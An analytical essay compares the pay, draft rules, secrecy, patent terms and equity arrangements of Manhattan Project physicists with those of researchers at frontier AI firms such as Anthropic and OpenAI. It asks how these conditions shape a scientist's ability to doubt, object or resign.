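# Wartime Service and Company Shares: How Working Conditions Shape Scientists' Moral Dissent, from the Manhattan Project to AI Firms

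## What is being compared, and why do AI researchers look to the atomic scientists?

The Manhattan Project was the US Army programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Some of its physicists spent years afterwards questioning whether they had been right to take part. Researchers at the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence now ask a similar question about their own work, and many of them look to the physicists for guidance. But the physicists served a government at war, under military secrecy and on modest pay, while the AI researchers work for competing businesses and often own shares in them. These working conditions may affect how easily a scientist can leave, object or reconsider, so a lesson that made sense at Los Alamos in 1945 could be a poor one for AI researchers in 2026.

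### The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938 two scientists in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus. Physicists who had fled Hitler worried about what his government might do with it. In the summer of 1939 a group that included several of these refugees decided to alert President Franklin Roosevelt by letter. They chose Albert Einstein to sign it because he was famous and already knew the Roosevelts, according to the National Archives' *Einstein Letter* (2011). The letter is dated 2 August. War then broke out in Europe, and the economist Alexander Sachs did not deliver it to Roosevelt until 11 October. Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter*, a US Department of Energy history page. He believed the German government was supporting uranium research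 and urged the American government to do the same.

Work went slowly until 1941, when a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research office, then concluded that his civilian committee could not manage construction on the scale required. As the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Manhattan Project* (2017) describes, he turned to the Army. General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942. Dozens of sites contributed, and four of them come up again and again in the history of the scientists' doubts:

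- **Chicago.** The university's Metallurgical Laboratory produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which also pointed to a way of making plutonium.
- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee.** Plants here enriched uranium, and a pilot reactor made plutonium.
- **Hanford, Washington.** Full-scale reactors made plutonium for the bombs.
- **Los Alamos, New Mexico.** J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed and built the weapons.

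The National Park Service, which helps run the surviving sites, puts the Manhattan Project's workforce at over 130,000. The museum's figure is more than 600,000, probably because it counts everyone who worked on the project at any point. Scientists were a small minority on either count.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 1939 | Sachs brings Einstein's letter to Roosevelt | OSTI |
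| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves the making of a bomb | National Park Service |
| 18 June 1942 | The Army sets up its Manhattan District | National Park Service |
| September 1942 to January 1943 | Groves approves Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Hanford | National Park Service |
| 2 December 1942 | The Chicago reactor sustains a chain reaction | National Park Service |
| 26 September 1944 | Hanford's first large reactor starts up | National Park Service |
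| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders | National Park Service |
| 16 June 1945 | A panel of scientists recommends using the bomb on Japan | National Museum of Nuclear Science & History |
| 16 July 1945 | The first test, Trinity, succeeds in New Mexico | National Park Service |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | National Park Service |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan announces its surrender | National Park Service |

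Germany, the reason the Manhattan Project began, surrendered ten weeks before the first atomic test. The museum estimates that the Hiroshima bomb killed between 90,000 and 166,000 people within four months, and that deaths at Nagasaki may have reached 80,000 by the end of 1945.

### The AI firms

A frontier AI firm is a company that develops the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI under Sam Altman, Anthropic under Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. They sell subscriptions to assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and charge other businesses to use the underlying models, increasingly for writing software and doing office work. They compete for customers and staff, and are not under military command. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) traces the firms' strategies and quarrels partly to the personal motives of the three men.

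Some of the people who make these products think the technology could kill everyone. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning of that kind, and a colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger was speaking of the next ten years and called the current risk low. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said days earlier that AI was speeding into a frightening and uncontrollable phase.

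### Change of mind, voice and exit

People use "reckoning" to mean both a scientist's examination of whether the work is right and whatever comes of it. The scientist may change their mind about the danger or rightness of the work, raise objections with a manager or in public, leave or refuse to join, or do none of these.

The British physicist James Chadwick is an example of how much a scientist's actions can differ from his beliefs. In a 1969 interview quoted in *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026), Chadwick recalled realising in spring 1941 that a nuclear bomb was inevitable. He began taking sleeping pills and, by his own account, had not missed a night in the 28 years since. He still became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project in 1943.

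The usual terms for leaving and objecting come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which considers what people do when a firm, a school or a government starts to serve them worse. They can go elsewhere, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty was his word for the attachment that keeps some people inside and complaining when they could have left. He thought exit tends to weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a bad public school move their children to a private one, the officials lose their most persistent critics and may well be glad to face fewer complaints.

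Brian Barry, a political theorist, objected in 1974 that Hirschman had folded two decisions into one. A person decides whether to leave and also whether to speak, so it is possible to resign noisily, and it is possible to stay and say nothing. Barry's correction fits the AI firms well. Several of the Anthropic staff who voiced alarm in September 2026 still worked there, as Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, reported. (Whether a warning about the technology amounts to an objection to one's own employer's work is less clear.)

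William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published a formal model in 2017 in which a citizen's complaint works only as a veiled threat to leave. The government gives way if it values keeping the citizen more than what it would concede, and if the citizen would lose less by leaving than the concession is worth. If leaving would mean a greater loss than that, complaint is useless. Hirschman expected nearly the opposite under a monopoly, where people who cannot leave have every reason to organise and to build channels for complaint. The two accounts can therefore give contrary predictions about a physicist in a guarded wartime laboratory, or a researcher who would forfeit shares by resigning.

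Both accounts assume that people already know they are unhappy. A person's interests may also shape what they believe in the first place. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one has an interest in reaching. In an influential paper, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) separated the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer, and argued that each affects which memories and rules of inference a person uses. Someone who wants to expect success in their studies may remember past successes more readily than failures, and may build a theory about why their character suits academic work. They feel objective because they do not notice that they are being selective.

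Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the contrary arguments are strong. If that is right, a stake in a company cannot make a researcher believe just anything. It should matter most where the evidence is thin and a clever person can argue either way, as with forecasts of catastrophe from AI.

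Critics in the 1970s pointed out that a self-serving conclusion may follow from what someone already believed, an objection Kunda took seriously. An AI researcher who judges the work safe enough may have thought so before taking the job, and may have taken it for that reason. So a match between interest and opinion is not enough to show motivated reasoning.

An incentive can therefore block one of the three responses (private doubt, public objection and resignation) and leave the others free. Employees who would lose shares by resigning have a financial reason to stay. The shares don't directly penalize admitting in private that the work is dangerous, though they may indirectly influence what employees believe. A secrecy law can punish public objection and still let a worker resign without giving reasons. If an incentive keeps someone from ever doubting the work, that person has no reason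 to object or leave, and looks from outside just like a colleague who has doubts but dares not voice them. So counts of resignations and open letters are weak evidence of what people inside a laboratory believe.

### Who draws the parallel, and for what purpose

Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that, of the dozens of comparisons made with AI, the one with nuclear weapons has won out. People use it for different purposes, and some officials use it to call for speed. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want international controls look instead to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

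Others focus on the scientists themselves. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, likens AI engineers who raise alarms to physicists who saw the danger early and felt powerless to limit it. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) draws a more demanding lesson, that scientists bear a heavy moral and political responsibility because they have considerable influence.

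Tallarita asks why many people at frontier AI firms continue with work they think might destroy civilisation. He searched the history of the bomb for reasons and found several that he hears again today. One is that discovery is inevitable. Another is that even people who understand a danger in theory cannot quite believe it will happen. A third is the race argument, which holds that one must build a dangerous thing before a worse party does. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, made this argument in 1940. They wrote that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unfit for Britain to use. But they added that Germany might be developing one, and that the best answer to such a weapon was the threat of another.

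Tallarita's source was Richard Rhodes's Pulitzer Prize-winning history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which has a following in the AI industry. Cory Weinberg, who visited Rhodes for The Information in 2026, describes the book as essential reading at Anthropic. The company's employee book club ordered 100 copies, and Rhodes came to San Francisco to speak to its members. Amodei counts the book among his favourites and says he identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then fought to keep it under human control. Szilard may appeal to him because Amodei is also building a technology he considers dangerous, and he gives it a 25% chance of going "really, really badly".

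Rhodes sees AI as less exceptional than his readers do. He told Weinberg that every new technology sets off a moral panic (seventeenth-century preachers called coal the "devil's excrement") and that societies slowly surround each one with legal and cultural controls. *Notes on Dark Sun*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, links the book's recent popularity to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that forecast a new Manhattan Project for AI. The essay recommends Rhodes's later history of the hydrogen bomb as the closer match, because by then America was racing a communist rival and scaling up a technology it already had. These anecdotes do not show how many AI researchers know the book, or whether it changed what any of them did.

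Joseph Martin and Marta Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that people who call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" misuse the history, invoking a famous success without asking what made it possible. By 1942 physicists had half a century of atomic and nuclear science behind them, and the remaining work was mostly engineering. The project also had a clear final test, and after Trinity everyone on it knew it had worked. The flight of scholars from Europe and then the war had brought most of the relevant experts under one direction. They had $2 billion to spend (about $30 billion in 2019 money) and were driven by fear of Hitler. Martin and Halina wrote that nobody understands intelligence as well as those physicists understood the atom, and that there is no agreement on how to recognise an artificial general intelligence.

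Parts of this are out of date. The largest technology companies now each spend more than $30 billion a year, much of it on computing for AI. Martin and Halina also wrote that worries about AI did not reach the scale of the Nazi threat, but Hubinger's estimate is much graver than that. The refugees of 1939, though, feared a bomb in enemy hands, while Hubinger fears the technology his own company is building. The argument about incentives has held up better. AI developed in profit-seeking companies, and Martin and Halina doubted that its enthusiasts would welcome seeing experts "plucked from their jobs" and shut away in a secret government laboratory. They preferred a comparison with the electrical grid, which began piecemeal in private hands and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

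They acknowledged one strong similarity, which is that technical specialists often have little say over how others use what they build. The Franck Report, written by a group of Chicago physicists, urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and foresaw much of the arms race, but the government used the bomb anyway. That record is hard to reconcile with Common Dreams' confidence in scientists' influence. Yet an AI researcher's position may differ because, as Gibbons notes, the heads of the AI companies themselves decide whether to release a model. An objection inside the firm can at least reach the person who makes that decision.

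Martin and Halina were attacking the idea of a crash programme. Their argument does not rule out a narrower comparison, focused on the differences between the conditions under which the two groups of scientists worked. This comparison raises two questions. Which setting, the wartime laboratory or the AI firm, makes it harder for a scientist to dissent or change their mind? And which of the physicists' lessons therefore do not apply to the people who build AI?

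## On what terms did the wartime physicists work?

The Army paid for the Manhattan Project, but most of its physicists worked for universities and companies that held government contracts. The University of Chicago employed the scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, and the University of California employed those at Los Alamos. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford, and industrial firms such as Tennessee Eastman operated the plants at Oak Ridge. Soldiers with technical training worked beside the civilians and drew Army pay.

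### The University of California's contract

Groves wanted to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, but some of the people Oppenheimer hoped to recruit, including the physicists Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, balked at joining a military laboratory. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) describes the university contract as the compromise that followed. In February 1943 Groves and James Conant, a chemist who helped run wartime research, promised that the laboratory would start out civilian. Its scientists would become commissioned officers when the dangerous work on the weapon began, in January 1944 at the earliest. Bacher submitted a resignation that would take effect if that happened. The civilian arrangement worked well enough that the Army dropped the plan, so his resignation never took effect. It had still allowed him to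 object by threatening to leave, at a time when Groves was struggling to find good people.

The contract began as an order for "certain investigations to be directed by Dr. J. R. Oppenheimer", at $150,000 for seven months. Robert Underhill, secretary to the university's governing Regents, negotiated it without learning its purpose. He understood that the laboratory would never have more than 250 people or spend more than $7.5 million a year. The university also charged overheads on its wartime research contracts, at a rate that started at 50% and fell to 30% in 1942. According to Seidel, these charges brought in $2.5 million more than the expected costs. Half of the surplus could go towards pensions, and the university returned the rest to the government. Seidel thinks the faculty were motivated more by patriotism than by profit.

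The university had little to do with running Los Alamos. It issued the pay cheques, bought equipment through an office in Los Angeles and, after six months, enrolled staff in a Californian pension scheme. Oppenheimer answered to Groves. The Regents did not know about the bomb, so a physicist with doubts about it could hardly have raised them there.

### Pay

Los Alamos set scientists' salaries in two ways. People who came from established jobs kept their old rate of pay, on a principle of "no loss, no gain". Universities normally paid for a ten-month year, so the laboratory raised academic salaries by a fifth to cover twelve months. A professor on $5,000 would receive $6,000. The laboratory paid younger scientists on a scale used by Bush's wartime research office, based on their degrees and how many years they had held them.

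Neither method of setting pay took much account of the work a person did at Los Alamos. Recruits from industry earned more than recruits from universities, and skilled technicians without degrees often earned more than young physicists. In June 1943 the laboratory proposed a system of regular rises for salaries up to $400 a month. The Army did not approve it until the following February, and for the first year nobody could be sure of promotion.

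The table converts some wartime rates into 2026 money by multiplying them by 19, roughly the factor by which American consumer prices have risen since 1943. The soldiers' figures are basic pay and leave out food and lodging.

| Pay | Wartime rate | In 2026 money |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos salary above which rises stopped | $400 a month | about $91,000 a year |
| Contractor's salary that needed approval from Groves and the Under Secretary of War | over $9,000 a year | over $170,000 a year |
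| Electrician building Hanford | up to $1.65 an hour | about $31 an hour |
| Soldier, technician third grade | $96 a month | about $22,000 a year |
| Soldier, technician fifth grade | $66 a month | about $15,000 a year |

Soldiers worked on the worst terms. They belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, which the Army created in 1943 for technically trained men it could no longer keep from being drafted. By May 1945, 29% of its members at Los Alamos had college degrees, and a few had doctorates. A soldier might do the same work as a civilian for a fraction of the pay, and have barracks duties as well. Married soldiers could not bring their wives to Los Alamos, or even to Santa Fe.

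Elsewhere on the project, scientists did better than the phrase "no loss, no gain" suggests. The Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge, compiled a personnel history of every site except Los Alamos and concluded that university scientists had probably received the largest raises of any group. The raises made up for lost academic privileges, such as lecture fees and book royalties, and narrowed the pay gap with colleagues from industry. Officials thought many of the scientists' demands excessive but met them because "the project could not succeed without their services". This is the paymaster's account, and part of the increase paid for a longer working year, but it shows that some physicists bargained over money and had the power to do so. After the war, complaints about pay and conditions led to a review, which recommended further increases in March 1946.

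Some of the risks were hard to insure. Security rules prevented Los Alamos staff from taking out new life insurance, and ordinary accident policies did not cover radiation injuries that might appear 10 or 15 years later. The government eventually deposited $1 million with the university, which could pay up to $10,000 for an injury from any of the hazards listed in a secret letter.

### The draft

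For a young man, the job's greatest benefit may have been that it kept him out of combat. The average scientific or technical worker at Los Alamos was under 30, so most were of draft age. The law did not let the Army exempt them as a group. Local draft boards decided each case, and the laboratory could not tell the boards what the man did.

From December 1943 the Manhattan District screened deferment requests itself and sent those it supported to the draft boards. By the end of 1946 it had approved 61,219 applications, including renewals. According to its records, it failed to keep only one needed employee of draft age, either as a civilian or as a soldier. When new rules made it hard to defer men under 22, the Army inducted the youngest scientists at Los Alamos and sent them straight back to the laboratory in uniform.

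This protection came with conditions. The Manhattan District would not support a deferment for a conscientious objector, an unauthorised striker or a habitual absentee, however important his work. It also refused to help "job jumpers". From December 1944 the national rules made a man liable to induction if he left essential work without his draft board's consent, even if the military had rejected him as unfit. The District declined to support deferments for 209 essential men, according to its own history. They returned to their jobs as soldiers or enlisted reservists.

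Under a separate rule, which covered workers of any age, an employer could refuse a certificate of availability to someone who left while still needed. This technically barred that person from another job for 60 days. Groves's remark, reported by Seidel, that civilian scientists had "complete freedom in their choice of jobs" is therefore more accurate for the time before they joined than for the time after. The draft put much less pressure on the leading scientists. Szilard, for example, was 46 in 1944, well past the age at which a deferment mattered.

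### Secrecy and surveillance

Compartmentalisation, the rule that each worker learned only what the job required, was much weaker inside Los Alamos than elsewhere. Scientists there had strongly opposed it. The Army let them talk freely within the laboratory, and in return it cut the laboratory off from the outside world. Anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training, but not technicians or clerks, could attend a weekly colloquium and get a fairly complete picture of the bomb. This freedom did not extend to other sites. Only named representatives could exchange information with Chicago, and they could not discuss weapon design. For months Los Alamos could not get reliable estimates of when the bomb material would arrive, and Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November 1943.

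The scientists who knew most about the weapon therefore lived under the tightest personal restrictions. Until the autumn of 1944, Los Alamos staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet acquaintances from outside, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Most put up with this, and a few wanted stricter rules. Staff also could not open accounts at the local bank, because the bank might have used the accounts to compile a list of who worked at the laboratory, and they filed state tax returns under a number instead of a name.

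In 1943 a rumour spread at the laboratory that someone was secretly opening letters. Groves investigated and found nothing, but many members of the laboratory then asked for official censorship, presumably because they preferred to know whether their mail was being read. Censorship began that December.

At Oak Ridge, the Army monitored plant workers through their unions. Its representatives attended union meetings and, with the unions' permission, read some of their official correspondence. The War Department also persuaded the National Labor Relations Board to suspend union elections on the project. A union local that wanted to represent the Los Alamos machine shops was still waiting in September 1946. The suspension removed a common way to complain collectively, though university laboratories did not generally recognise unions anyway.

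Individual scientists could also attract suspicion. Groves regarded Szilard "at best as troublesome and at worst as an enemy agent", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, and Army agents followed him. Szilard openly criticised compartmentalisation. In February 1944 he prepared notes for a conversation with Bush about how the project was run, with a part on the "Psychological Situation of the Scientists". Copies of the notes were still classified as secret in 1956, according to Szilard's correspondence with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army.

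The Espionage Act of 1917 backed up these rules and applied to everyone, including people who had left the project. By the 1940s, passing defence information to someone not entitled to it could bring ten years in prison, and passing it to the enemy in wartime could bring the death penalty.

### Who stood to gain?

People sometimes contrast the atomic scientists with today's AI researchers by saying that nobody on the Manhattan Project stood to get rich. This is nearly true, largely because the government took the patents.

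In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt directed the government to control the project through patents as far as possible. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Patenting the bomb* that this was an improvised attempt to bring the new weapon under legal control. He told WVIA (2008), a public broadcaster, that the government wanted "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". Officials also worried that scientists who owned patents might use them to influence what happened to their inventions. The policy therefore denied scientists a possible way to object to how their work was used, as well as a chance to make a fortune from it.

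The wartime physicists had to assign their rights in any atomic invention to their governments. Secretary of War Henry Stimson described the rule as covering all personnel, scientific and industrial, in a passage quoted by the law professor Picker (2014). Consultants had to sign before they heard anything about the project. The customary payment was one dollar. The physicist Richard Feynman later said he insisted on receiving his dollar and spent it on treats for his colleagues. By the end of 1946 the government had logged 5,600 inventions, according to the Manhattan District's patent history (1946).

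Szilard had a stronger claim than most, because his work predated the project. He conceived of a chain reaction in 1933 and took out a British patent on it, which he insisted on keeping secret, as Wellerstein recounts on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Wellerstein told MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, in 2014 that physicists of Szilard's generation had begun to use patents to control their work and any profits from it. For Szilard, then, a dispute about patents was partly about who should control atomic energy.

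He also wanted to be paid. After long negotiations, in which he had his own lawyer, the War Department gave him $15,417.60 in 1943 (about $290,000 in 2026 money) for inventions made before November 1940. He later raised the matter again, but the Atomic Energy Commission held him to the settlement. In 1956 it sent him a list of 17 patent cases filed in his name, most with co-inventors. Only one had become an issued patent, for the reactor he devised with Enrico Fermi.

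A few others received much more. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 to Fermi and his former colleagues in Rome for their method of slowing neutrons, and in 1955 it paid $400,000 to Glenn Seaborg and three colleagues for their work on plutonium. The inventors divided these sums, which come to about $3.7 million and $5 million today. Both inventions were older than the Army's project and the money came years after the war, so neither payment gave a physicist at Los Alamos much reason to keep quiet in 1945.

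The companies had more to gain. Many worked for their costs plus a fixed fee, and some kept commercial rights to use their inventions outside atomic energy. General Electric at first insisted on owning any invention that was not important to the project. DuPont went to the other extreme. For Hanford it accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and refused all patent rights. Critics in the 1930s had called the company a "merchant of death" for its profits on munitions in the First World War, and it did not want to hear that again. (It was less self-denying elsewhere, and its other contracts had the standard patent terms.)

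Most physicists could hope for professional advancement. Los Alamos offered them the chance to work with Fermi, Hans Bethe and, on his visits, Niels Bohr, on problems that nobody had solved. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton joined after the government cancelled the group's project and left it with nothing to do. "Like a bunch of professional soldiers we signed up", one member recalled. Building a reputation took longer, because nobody could publish the work or explain it to a prospective employer until the secrecy lifted.

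The clearest example of a career reward is Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who ran Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory. After the war, the university's Regents wanted to give up Los Alamos. Lawrence, who wanted $9.6 million from the Atomic Energy Commission for a new particle accelerator, helped persuade them to stay. Seidel writes, "He got his arrangement and his Bevatron." The money was not for Lawrence personally, but he needed the goodwill of the agency that made the bombs. Of all the rewards, this one looks most likely to have discouraged a senior physicist from objecting, though it mattered more after 1945 than during the war.

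### What a physicist would lose by leaving

A soldier could not resign. If the Army transferred him off the project, it kept track of him and made sure he did not go to Europe or anywhere else the enemy might capture him.

A civilian of draft age could leave, but he risked losing his deferment. The military might then send him into combat, or back to the same job on a soldier's pay.

Established professors had far less to fear, because many were on leave from their universities and could go back. Hughes, the physicist who ran the personnel office at Los Alamos, returned to his old position at Washington University in St Louis in 1944, after a year. A professor who left this way gave up the work, the company of his colleagues there and any say in how the project went. He kept his career and probably a similar monthly income, and he had no shares to forfeit, whereas an AI researcher's may be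 worth millions. The government owned his wartime inventions whether he stayed or not. But he lost access to secret information and still had to keep the secrets he knew, so he could not tell his colleagues at home what he had worked on or why he had stopped.

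## On what terms do AI researchers work?

AI companies pay their researchers partly in salary and partly in equity (shares in the company or rights to them). Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was advertising base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers. Even the lower figure is almost four times the salary at which regular rises stopped at Los Alamos, in today's money. Equity is often worth several times the salary, and it comes with conditions that affect whether a researcher can afford to leave or criticise the company.

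### From grant to cash

Terms vary between firms, but an employee of a private company usually goes through these stages:

1. Grant. The company promises the new employee a number of shares, or options to buy shares later at a fixed "exercise price". An option is worth having only if the share price rises above the exercise price.
2. Vesting. The grant becomes the employee's own in instalments, typically over four years. Anyone who leaves loses the part that has not vested.
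3. Waiting period. Many firms let nothing vest in the first months, commonly the first year. Someone who goes before then gets no equity at all.
4. Tender offer. A private company's shares have no open market, so the company arranges a sale in which staff can sell some vested shares to investors or back to the company.
5. Listing. The company offers shares to the public on a stock exchange, and from then on they have a daily price.
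6. Lock-up. For some months after the listing, staff and other insiders may sell only in stages, or not at all.

Employees can hold valuable vested equity but be short of cash until they can sell it. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, notes that staff may owe tax on their equity before they can sell any of it to pay the bill. Employees with options must also pay the exercise price to turn them into shares. Many American start-ups give employees who leave only about three months to do this, after which even vested options lapse. A person who resigns from a private company may therefore have to find a large sum quickly or lose part of what they had already earned.

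### OpenAI

OpenAI paid its roughly 4,000 employees an average of about $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, a total equal to 46% of its revenue. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, took the average from The Wall Street Journal and judged that the pay was meant to stop rivals from poaching staff. According to *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, a note by the American employee-ownership group NCEO, the average was 34 times that of 18 other large technology companies in the year each went public. NCEO adds that an average like this can hide wide differences between employees.

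The company has also made it easier for new staff to keep some equity if they leave early. In 2025 it cut the wait before shares begin to vest from a year to six months, and that December The Wall Street Journal reported that it was ending the wait. The stated aim was to let newcomers take risks without fear of losing their jobs before any shares had vested. A researcher who joins, dislikes what they find and leaves after four months now keeps four months' worth of shares, instead of none as under the old rule.

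OpenAI staff have had unusually good chances to sell their shares. Wilson counts at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, which brought employees more than $9 billion. Of that, $6.6 billion came from a tender offer in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. In August 2026 staff sold about $7 billion more, at an $852 billion valuation, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier sales, but this time OpenAI bought them itself. Former employees could sell too, so people with vested shares could leave before August and still take part. In June 2026, OpenAI had filed draft papers for a listing.

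### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic held its first staff share sale in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion, and arranged another early in 2026. In the second sale, investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, but staff sold less than that. 金融界 suggests that some employees expected a better price after a stock market listing.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). They closed the next day at $88.30.

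Anthropic's filings show that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and about 1.1 billion other share awards. The company had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, which gives an average of roughly 340,000 options and 210,000 other share awards per employee.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on options | 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) | about $144 billion |
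| Value of other awards | 1.1 billion × $83 | about $91 billion |
| Total | $144 billion + $91 billion | about $235 billion |
| Average per employee | $235 billion ÷ 5,300 | about $44 million |

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, gives a slightly lower total of $232 billion and the same average. Anthropic's $44 million is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million. OpenAI's figure is the cost of one year's stock pay, while Anthropic's is the value of all the awards that staff had built up and still held, at a share price far above the price when most of them joined.

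Most employees probably have much less than $44 million, because early staff got their options cheaply. Options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting. At the listing price of $83, 100,000 of those options would bring a gain of about $8.2 million, while 100,000 with an exercise price of $70 would bring $1.3 million. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, received 14 million options at $1.30 in 2024, which would bring him a gain of about $1.1 billion.

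Hill, a private-markets investment firm, estimates that 598 people other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. Together they would have at least $60 billion, a quarter of the total, and probably much more. Another research firm, Sacra, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees had *vested* equity worth $1 million or more before tax. If so, at least 2,500 of the 5,300 current staff had less than $1 million vested. Cameron attributes the 2,800 figure to Hill and sets the threshold at $10 million, so one of the reports may have mixed up the estimates. Both firms relied on models because Anthropic has not published who holds what.

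The average also uses an inaccurate total and a headcount that doesn't match it. Some of the awards may not have vested, and some may belong to former staff, who are not among the 5,300. In the other direction, the total leaves out shares that employees already own outright, though the lock-up terms suggest this omission is fairly small. Under those terms, staff, former staff and non-founder directors can sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, capped at 10% of the group's holdings. That implies the group holds about 3.15 billion shares, compared with the 2.9 billion in the calculation.

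The average excludes the seven co-founders. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price, each stake was worth $19.9 billion.

### Anthropic's lock-up

Ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell up to another 35% once Anthropic has published its 2026 results. They can sell the rest in stages over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Other restricted shares can be sold sooner, starting 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, according to an amended filing of 10 November summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). In early December 2026, a typical employee therefore still has at least nine-tenths of the stake they held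 at the listing. The lock-up also applies to former employees, so nobody can sell their shares sooner by resigning.

Before the listing, Anthropic considered a further restriction. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* relayed a report that ordinary staff might have to sell through preset trading plans, which fix sales in advance. Listed companies more often let staff sell during set periods after each earnings report. Under a preset plan, a researcher who became alarmed could not sell quickly and then speak out. Insider-trading law already has some of this effect, because employees who know of a serious, undisclosed problem may not sell on the basis of that knowledge. So employees with the most important information to disclose may have to speak out while they still hold their shares.

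Owning shares gives staff little control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, while a trust elects most of the board. Employees receive a separate class of stock that can vote only on "certain limited matters" and has no financial value. Employees' fortunes therefore depend on decisions they can hardly influence as shareholders, so any influence has to come from their work or what they say.

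### Google DeepMind and Meta

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have long been publicly traded, so their researchers can normally sell vested shares during permitted trading periods without waiting for a tender offer or the end of a lock-up. Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising and cloud computing, so bad news about AI models would probably cost a Google DeepMind researcher proportionally less than an Anthropic researcher.

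DeepMind has used a different restraint, the non-compete clause. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its staff in Britain had terms barring them from working for a rival for six months or a year, while the company kept paying them. Wartime rules could keep an essential worker out of another job for only 60 days. The DeepMind restriction matters most to someone who wants to move to a firm they consider safer, and much less to someone who wants to stop building AI. California law voids most non-compete clauses, so researchers in San Francisco can usually go straight to a competitor.

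### How equity discourages leaving and speaking

Suppose a researcher receives 48,000 shares, of which 1,000 vest each month with no waiting period. The price stays at $100, so the whole grant is worth $4.8 million. The researcher has sold nothing by month 4, but by months 24 and 48 has sold half of the vested shares in tender offers. Leaving aside tax, this is how matters stand if the researcher resigns at each point:

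| Resigns after | Unvested shares, lost | Vested shares, unsold | Cash from sold shares | Loss if the price then falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $4.4 million | $0.4 million | none | $40,000 |
| 24 months | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $120,000 |
| 48 months | none | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $240,000 |

With a six-month waiting period, the researcher who left after four months would lose the entire $4.8 million.

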